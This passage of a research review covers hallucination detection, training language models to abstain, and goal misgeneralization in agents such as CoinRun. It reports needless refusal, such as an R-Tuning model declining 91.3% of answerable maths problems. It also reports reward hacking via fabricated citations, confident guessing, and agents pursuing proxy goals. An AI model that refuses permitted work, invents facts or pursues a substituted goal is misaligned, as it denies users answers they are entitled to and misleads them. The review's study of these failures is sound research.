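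where h_i is the list of numbers that represents the token at one layer, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, this probe scored 0.87 and a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The training labels came from Claude, which searched the web for each name or date. They were imperfect: in a test with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

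Other successors also avoid repeated sampling. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the model's average and highest uncertainty across the tokens of a single answer. This test might miss a stock phrase, since the model is rarely uncertain about any of the words in one. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a probe that uses only the activity the question produces in the model, so a system could decline before writing anything. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the middle layers of compressed models contain a usable signal of hallucination.

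These probes are trained on wrong answers in general, and projection may account for only a small share of those. A probe could target projection more closely by measuring what the model has encoded about the input. The classifier that counted the legs of five-legged animals from the vision encoder's output was a probe of this kind. Comparing its count with the model's answer would catch many wrong answers of "four", but every feature that might matter would need its own trained probe.

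### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores and larger models won't fix out-of-distribution detection. A detector should establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Distance methods instead check whether the input produces unusual features inside the model, and confidence methods check whether the model is unsure which label to give. Both can therefore miss inputs from a different source and flag inputs from the same source as the training data.

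In an experiment directly relevant to projection, they trained a classifier on cats, airplanes and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The overlap that would lead the classifier to call a dog a cat also keeps the detector from flagging the dog. Confidence is unreliable for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Classifiers give low confidence to familiar photographs that show several objects, and they give some unfamiliar striped textures as much confidence as familiar pictures.

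Their objection to likelihoods is mathematical. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x comes from outside the training distribution depends on the ratio

p(x | outside) / p(x),

and a likelihood gives only the denominator. In one of their examples, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outside data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data detects the outside data with an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, raises this to 0.92, because it treats every step to the right as more suspicious.

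This objection only partly applies to the relative distance used by Ren and colleagues. Apart from constants, subtracting the distance to general web text is the same as taking the logarithm of the ratio above, with web text representing "outside". This probably helps explain the method's good results, but it also means that the method depends on a suitable choice of outside data. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test of single inputs can work against every possible alternative. Li and colleagues met the same limit when they added an "anything else" class to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of that class. The classifier recognized bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters or mice.

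Li and colleagues want to determine whether an input's kind was in the training data. Even a perfect answer would not be enough to detect many of the failures in earlier sections. The table shows what a detector would do if it were always right about this.

| Case | Kind of input in the training data? | Result of perfect detection |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE turns a blurred cat into a dog | yes, but rare | accepts the cat and misses the error |
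| CycleGAN removes a tumour | yes | accepts the scan and misses the error |
| A classifier of cats, airplanes and trucks sees a dog | no | rejects the dog and prevents the error |
| The English–French model receives a legal text | no, though the vocabulary is similar | rejects the text and loses a good translation |

In the first two cases, the input is legitimate and the error arises during generation, so a check has to compare the output with the input.

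## Training language models to say they do not know

A language model can decline to answer without an outside detector, because it can write "I don't know." Developers can finetune it to do so, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The hard part is teaching it which questions to decline.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied unfamiliar queries, which resemble the finetuning data but require knowledge the pretrained model lacks. A request for the biography of an obscure person is one example. A finetuned model tends to answer such queries with the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar examples in its finetuning data.

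### Where the fallback answer comes from

When a finetuning question is familiar, pretraining has already linked it to its answer, and finetuning only has to bring that link out. An unfamiliar question has no such link, so its answer is hard to learn. The model can still lower its loss by learning what sort of answer unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call the best such answer an intelligent "blind guess":

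P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the examples (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf.

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, xᵢ is a question, sᵢ is its target answer or reward, and L is the loss. This formula resembles the one for the optimal constant solution in image classifiers, but it sums over only the unfamiliar finetuning examples, not the whole training set.

The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by giving it to the pretrained model after a few sample questions. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, they recorded how little probability the model gave the correct letter. For TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, they counted the model's wrong answers in 12 attempts.

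Researchers finetuned two language models on MMLU questions. The first model's training labels were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second model's labels had the same even spread on familiar questions, but half of the unfamiliar questions were labelled B and the other half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 25% for each letter and the second model's towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

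The second model shows that the unfamiliar finetuning examples determine the fallback. Suppose half of its finetuning examples were unfamiliar. A and D would then make up a quarter of all its labels, so a model that fell back on the label distribution of the whole finetuning set would still choose one of them a quarter of the time. The second model instead moved towards never choosing either. An answer can therefore become the default if it is common among the unfamiliar examples, even if it is less common overall.

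On TriviaQA, the researchers compared three ways of labelling the same kind of data.

| Labels on familiar questions | Labels on unfamiliar questions | Responses to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Mostly invented answers |
| Correct answers | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| Some of each | Some of each | Some of each |

In the first row, finetuning only on correct answers taught the model to make up answers. It learned to give every question a specific answer, even though it could not learn most of the unfamiliar facts.

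The third model was trained with as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but its labels were unrelated to whether a question was familiar. Suppose 40% of the examples carry the label. If those are exactly the examples with unfamiliar questions, the model minimizes its loss by declining them and answering the rest. If the labels are scattered at random, it minimizes its loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 40% on every question. It would then decline 40% of the questions it could have answered and attempt 60% of those it couldn't. In the experiment, the third model declined questions at the same rate regardless of how familiar they were.

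### When a guess pays

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess among four letters has an expected score of 5 × 0.25 − 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, so answering is better only if 5p − 3 is positive, which requires p above 60%.

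As expected from the arithmetic, the first version guessed at random more often and the second abstained more often as questions became less familiar. The reward alone made the difference, so nobody had to label the unfamiliar questions in advance.

Long answers are harder to reward, since a biography can contain ten true statements and five false ones. Developers often use a reward model, a second network that predicts how good a response is. But some inputs are unfamiliar to the reward model too. When Kang and colleagues trained one on data in which all the unfamiliar answers were correct, it predicted high rewards for unfamiliar answers, including false ones. When all the unfamiliar answers in training were wrong, it predicted low rewards for them.

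Predicting too high a reward is the more harmful mistake, because it encourages the language model to add false facts. To avoid this, the researchers trained a "conservative" reward model from Llama 2 7B, using texts that Llama 2 7B had written itself. Subjects unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote the texts, which usually got them wrong, so unfamiliar statements in the training data mostly had low scores. The standard reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which could include true facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of texts, giving +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

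| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so the gain came from leaving out false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. (It was a television series.)

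All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, finetuned separately for each task. Kang and colleagues say that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are common.

### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests work like the first of those two rewards, penalizing a wrong answer no more than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower under its rubric than a response containing invented facts.

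Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. Under ordinary grading, which counts only correct answers, the second model scores higher, 73 to 70. If graders subtract 3 points for each wrong answer, the second model's score falls to 73 − 81 = −8 and the first model's stays at 70.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (Kang's second reward is the same rule at 60%, with the points doubled.) Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a new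 test of hallucination would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

Right-or-wrong grading can also encourage projection, because the best guess is the most probable answer. For the same reason, the most accurate program for blurred cats and dogs returned a dog every time. If one answer is much more common than the rest, a model that maximizes its score will give that answer to every question it can't otherwise settle. Questions about birthdays don't have this effect, because birthdays are spread too evenly over the year.

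Grading can't be the only cause of hallucination. By Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, before any grading has influenced it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two in an experiment. It tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer.

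Better exams would leave other incentives in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) says that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. It also cites a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, but the proof doesn't show that errors must be common or that models can't decline to answer more often.

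### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had false premises or answers that nobody knows. Others lacked essential information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog at a stated dose per kilogram. Any response that expressed doubt or pointed out the problem counted as abstaining. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

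Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. In a comparison of Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models did hardly any better. The models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the main problem was that they answered when they should have abstained.

Training models to reason made them less likely to say they do not know. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem,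 much as vision-language models described images they had not been given.

The stages of training offer some evidence about the cause. The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, published a version after each stage. Finetuning on example responses, and then on comparisons between better and worse responses, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it, as the argument about grading would predict. But abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example responses included few questions of that kind. If so, the content of the finetuning data mattered there, as it did in Kang's experiments.

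More reasoning raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained doubt before the model gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers. A prompt listing the situations in which to abstain helped in AbstentionBench, so part of the failure is in how models use signs of doubt they already have.

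Those tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of open models, including Qwen3-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Overall, the ordinary versions did better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while the reasoning versions tended to do worse on the unanswerable ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 instructions for robots. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the object wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT 5.4 made it decline less often.

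### Paying models to abstain

If rewards cause the guessing, changing them should reduce it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. They also trained a version in which abstaining received −1, the same as a wrong answer.

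The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose one answer is wrong and the other is "I don't know". If both earn −1, both equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, it is above the average of −0.5 and becomes more likely. But if the group also includes a right answer, abstaining may fall below the average and become less likely.

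The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Finetuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward, abstaining costs 1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward, abstaining costs 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

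The last two rows are close to the experiment that the argument about grading lacks, since they use the same model and questions and differ only in the reward for abstaining. Removing the penalty for abstaining halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. This doesn't show that public benchmarks lead companies to choose the reward that penalizes abstaining.

More correct answers were lost when the model had no documents and had to rely on memory. Averaged over four sets of questions, training Qwen2.5-7B with the reward that did not penalize abstaining, rather than the one that did, cut wrong answers from 70.6% to 12.9%, but it also cut correct answers from 28.6% to 18.6%. Some of those lost answers would have been lucky guesses, and in other cases the model probably abstained needlessly.

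Wei and colleagues also tried other values for abstaining. In theory, a value of −0.5 should make the model answer when its confidence is above 25%, and +0.5 only when it is above 75%. On CRAG, raising the value from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. That makes the model too cautious for a user who considers avoiding a wrong answer as important as getting a correct one, though someone asking about drug doses might still prefer the higher value.

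### Needless refusals on new kinds of question

R-Tuning, one of the methods in the table, is similar to Kang's second labelling. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. This worked moderately well on factual questions. They then tested the finetuned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model got 83.0% of the problems right, while the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right.

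It may have learned to decline by default when a question was unlike those in its training, whether or not it could find the answer. Kang and colleagues would not have seen this, because their test questions came from the same sets as their finetuning questions. The model trained with TruthRL's reward declined only 2.7% of the mathematics problems and answered 84.6% correctly. After training only on CRAG, it also made far fewer errors on three other sets of factual questions.

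A good test for needless refusal includes questions that the model should answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question, one that includes the right answer and one that replaces it with a wrong answer. Both versions let the model abstain. A model that always abstains would do perfectly on the second version and fail the first.

Reinforcement learning can lead to needless refusal too. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network on a simple maze task. The network earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 for an error, and c for retreating to a safe square. When c was 0.1, the network stopped retreating. When c was 0.3 or more, it soon stopped solving mazes and retreated every time.

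The safe square was easy to reach, so early in training it paid better than a long attempt that usually failed. Once a network retreats 99.9% of the time, it almost never tries the maze, and training has almost no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else. Their alternative is to maximize

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

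As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to solve something never disappears.

They used this objective to train language models on mathematics, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and not guessing. These instructions are a verbal version of the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. On the AIME competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% with the ordinary reward to 8.9%, and correct answers fell by 3.1 points. The model with the ordinary reward got at most 20.9% right, so the drop is at least a seventh of its correct answers.

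TruthRL's reward is equivalent to c = 0.5, and the models trained with it did not collapse in this way, so a plain reward for abstaining can work. TruthRL started from models that already got many of the questions right, and it penalized them for moving too far from their original behaviour. Either of these could have prevented the collapse.

### Stating a confidence instead

A model can also give an answer along with the probability that it is right, and leave the user to decide what is good enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

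R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence costs an average of 0.40, while claiming 60% costs 0.24. No other claim costs less than that.

A model that accurately states its chance of being right, p, earns an average reward of p², so its best strategy is to give the likeliest answer. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. With a logarithmic penalty, the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0, but an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60% confidence, would earn less, averaging 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07.

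Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
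| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its stated confidence less reliable on new kinds of question. RLCR made it more reliable, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points, which is a large gap. If a user accepted only answers with confidence above 80%, far fewer than 80% of them could be correct. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

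A model trained with RLCR can abstain when its stated confidence falls below a threshold. Arora and colleagues compared this approach with their own method on two small Qwen3 models, and their method solved more mathematics problems with fewer errors.

### How often frontier models decline

The most recent figures for leading models come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026. Like TruthRL, it adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

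The published scores are enough to estimate how two of these models divided their answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Fable 5.1 would score nine points higher than Carbon under ordinary grading. But if graders deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

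Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct. It is 11% for Carbon and, by the same calculation, about 69% for Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, so it must either have less knowledge than those three models or decline more questions it could have answered correctly.

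Net scores have risen quickly. When the original test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The new version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the gains don't always come from better abstention. Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 by getting more answers right, not by hallucinating less (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

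The test covers only factual recall. A model that declines to guess an obscure date may still count four legs on a five-legged dog, because high-confidence wrong answers pass the threshold for answering.

### Could an image generator learn to decline?

None of the image generators described so far learned to decline unfamiliar inputs. PULSE returns "no image found" because of a fixed rule about pixels that its developers added to the search. The closest cases are models that produce text, namely a version of Whisper finetuned to return an empty transcript for noise and the vision-language models that Ahmed and colleagues finetuned to decline blank or mismatched pictures.

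The same reward could in principle train a face upsampler, since its developers can check the results against the original photographs. Suppose it earned +2 for a face of the right racial group, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, and considered only White and Black faces in StyleGAN's proportions. If the pixels favoured a Black face by five to one, White would still have a probability of 59%, just below the 60% threshold, so the program would decline instead of returning a White face. If the pixels favoured a White face by five to one, White would have a probability of 97%, and the program would answer. Fewer Black people would get a White face, but many would get no picture, while the program would still work for most White people.

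## A game-playing agent that ignores the coin: is this goal misgeneralization?

Rewards can teach a face upsampler to decline only if declining earns more reward on some of its training pictures. More generally, training can't correct a behavior that it never penalizes. The standard example is a program that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game.

In each level of CoinRun, the player starts at the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) on 100,000 levels, each with a different layout. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

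The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level. During training, going right had always led to the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards.

This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains the term with the same experiment and distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where developers give a system an imperfect version of the intended goal. CoinRun's reward was correct, since only the coin earned points.

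### How much variety was enough

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method, and its agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible. The coin therefore had little or no influence on where either agent went.

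Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it, and more variation reduced the problem further. Shah and colleagues also found that an agent trained with the coin only in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues didn't test any percentages between 0 and 2. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues did, in three maze games, for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse didn't learn to look for the cheese unless it was somewhere else in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, and it was 1% in the third game. So 2% isn't a general threshold.

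They also prove that a few varied levels may not be enough. If each level is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that gets within 0.01 points of the best possible average score could therefore still produce this mouse. Training gives a vision-language model a similarly weak incentive to count legs if only one dog in 1,000 has three.

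The proposed remedy uses regret, the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. The training program repeats the levels with the most regret, so a mouse that ignores the cheese keeps getting levels where it loses points by doing so. In the corner game, every version of the method worked when 1% of the levels were varied. The method was less reliable in the keys-and-chests game, where the program had trouble estimating the best possible score.

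### Lost abilities and wrong goals

An agent can also fail because it loses its abilities. In slides about the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees the game with the wrong contrast. When Shah and colleagues turned another agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. A low score alone doesn't show whether an agent has lost its abilities or is pursuing the wrong goal.

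Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They calculate p_agt(τ), the probability of that path averaged over many programs that each pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ), its probability averaged over programs that only follow fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of them. Goal misgeneralization then means that the reward in the new setting is low and, on average,

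p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried this on a small grid, with paths they had constructed themselves. A path leading straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

It can also be hard to say which goal an agent has. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right". But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin and gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall.

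The difference between the two kinds of failure matters because a remedy for one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would probably reduce failures of ability, but they would also help an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more competently.

### A definition that doesn't need rewards

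Image generators and speech recognizers often train without rewards, so the CoinRun definition doesn't easily apply to them. Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that covers any learning system. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the system received correct feedback in training and, in the new setting, is capable of the intended task but behaves in a way that fits some other goal, which also fits its behaviour in training. They count a system as capable if developers could adapt it to do the task well quickly, compared with training it from scratch. They call this criterion for capability provisional.

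Their language-model example uses Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues about sums such as x + y − 3. In each one, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the result once it knew all the values. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question first, and none of the sample dialogues contradicted that goal.

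A system can meet this definition without wanting anything or representing a goal internally. Shah and colleagues even include an image classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but learned to detect snow, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. The objection that a generator has no goals therefore has little force against their definition, although it has force against the CoinRun one. But under such a wide definition, almost any consistent mistake looks like success at some other task. To limit this, Shah and colleagues look for examples where the system performs a non-trivial task almost perfectly.

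### Do the white face and "thanks for watching" count?

The white face that PULSE made from Barack Obama's photograph and Whisper's "thanks for watching" both resemble the CoinRun failure at first. The face was realistic and the text is fluent, so both models kept some of their ability. If most training examples call for a typical output, a model that makes typical outputs can also get nearly the same training score as one that represents its input, just as an agent that went right scored nearly the same as one that went for the coin.

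The comparison with the coin-ignoring agent works poorly for PULSE. StyleGAN, the generator behind it, was trained only to produce realistic faces and had no input photograph to represent. Its developers wanted it to produce typical faces. PULSE's search then accepted any face that matched the small picture when shrunk, including the wrong person's. This failure is closer to misspecification, because the program met a target that didn't capture what users wanted.

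It is also unclear whether PULSE can do the intended task. The blurred animal pictures in the tests lacked much of the information that would identify a cat, and no quick adaptation could restore it. The CoinRun agent improved greatly when 2% of its training levels were varied. Cats made up 20% of PULSE's training pictures, and it still turned most of the blurred cats into dogs. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but unbalanced data, heavy blur and the search method are enough to explain PULSE's errors without assuming it has a goal.

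Whisper is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization. After a little finetuning, it returned nothing for most city sounds and lost hardly any accuracy on speech. By the provisional test, the original model was therefore capable of the intended task most of the time. The original model's behaviour also fits another task, writing what captions usually contain.

It is less clear that Whisper's feedback in training was correct. If its unpublished training data paired closing music with "thanks for watching", the examples themselves were wrong. The prior alone may also be enough to explain the output, because a model that gets little information from the sound would favour common captions anyway.

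Judged by the same questions, CycleGAN's removal of tumours is not goal misgeneralization, because it lowered the loss its developers had chosen. The altered riddles and the pictures of five-legged animals are more promising candidates. In the riddles, the word that decides the answer is perfectly legible. For the pictures, the vision encoders usually encoded the number of legs, but the models' answers rarely reflected it.

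### How to tell the two readings apart

If a model encodes a detail but doesn't use it, that doesn't prove the model has the wrong goal, since a strong prior could also outweigh the detail. A better test would change the output while the model is producing it. Researchers could choose a clear input with a rare correct answer, check that the model has encoded the relevant detail, and replace the beginning of its output with a correct beginning. For a diffusion model, this could be a half-finished picture that already shows the right features.

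One way to test whether the system is steering towards typical outputs is to give it a clear, correct start and let it complete the output. If weak evidence and unbalanced data explain the failure, the rest of the output should follow that start. A system steering towards typical outputs should return to one anyway, just as an agent with a destination goes around an obstacle. None of the image experiments described earlier included this test.

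Some results with language models come close to goal misgeneralization. On altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B often started correctly and then returned to the familiar solution. This resembles steering toward that solution, although the model had written the correct start itself and may have dismissed the altered condition as a typo. A repeat of the test would need an altered condition that is clearly intentional.

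Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used identical questions in both settings to rule out differences in the model's ability. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they finetuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to respond in one of two roles. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while "Bob" did the opposite. At first, the model used each role about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A.

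| Label on the same questions | Accuracy before rewards | Accuracy after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 63% |
| B | 40% | 0% |

The model could still answer the questions, as it did under the other label. The rewards had made it choose the role of Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses questions labelled B. The experiment shows that an ability can remain unused, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had taught the model both roles.

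### ACE: keeping both goals and asking which is right

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI describe problems like CoinRun as model splintering. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, explain the term with the old definition of death as the heart stopping. A police robot using that definition would arrest heart surgeons, because a transplant patient's heart stops during the operation, even though the patient later wakes up. Two features that used to occur together, a stopped heart and death, no longer always do. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

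Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried this with an agent called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation:

1. The agent trained with the coin at the far right, as before.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and saved images from the first 50 time steps, without receiving any reward.
3. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
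4. A "prudent" version then pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person one image for each goal and asked which was right. The answer is a single bit of information.
5. After the person chose the coin, that version trained for another 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the reward.

The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels. For comparison, they included a simple program that only moves and jumps to the right.

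| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simple program by only 3.63 points, and ACE with human feedback beat it by 16.20 points. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while ACE went back for the coin.

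The paper's full title claims to solve goal misgeneralization, but ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test an agent trained on the true reward in levels with moved coins, so we can't tell how many of those misses happened because the levels were hard. ACE also had more help than the single bit, because it explored and trained on levels of the kind used in the test.

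The larger problem is that ACE is proprietary and the paper doesn't explain how the algorithm produced the two reward functions. That is the difficult step, since an agent has to generate "get the coin" as a possible goal before anyone can choose it. The paper therefore doesn't let outsiders reproduce this step or judge whether it would work with hundreds of possible goals.

### The case for recognizing unfamiliar situations first

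The developers of ACE knew that the new levels were different and gave it time to explore them. A deployed system would have to notice such a change itself. In August 2026, Armstrong argued that this ability should come first. He says people handle a new situation by noticing that it doesn't fit, picking out the features that matter, and then reasoning about what to do. He thinks language models are good at the reasoning but poor at the first two steps. Noticing alone would be useful, because the system could then stop or call a person.

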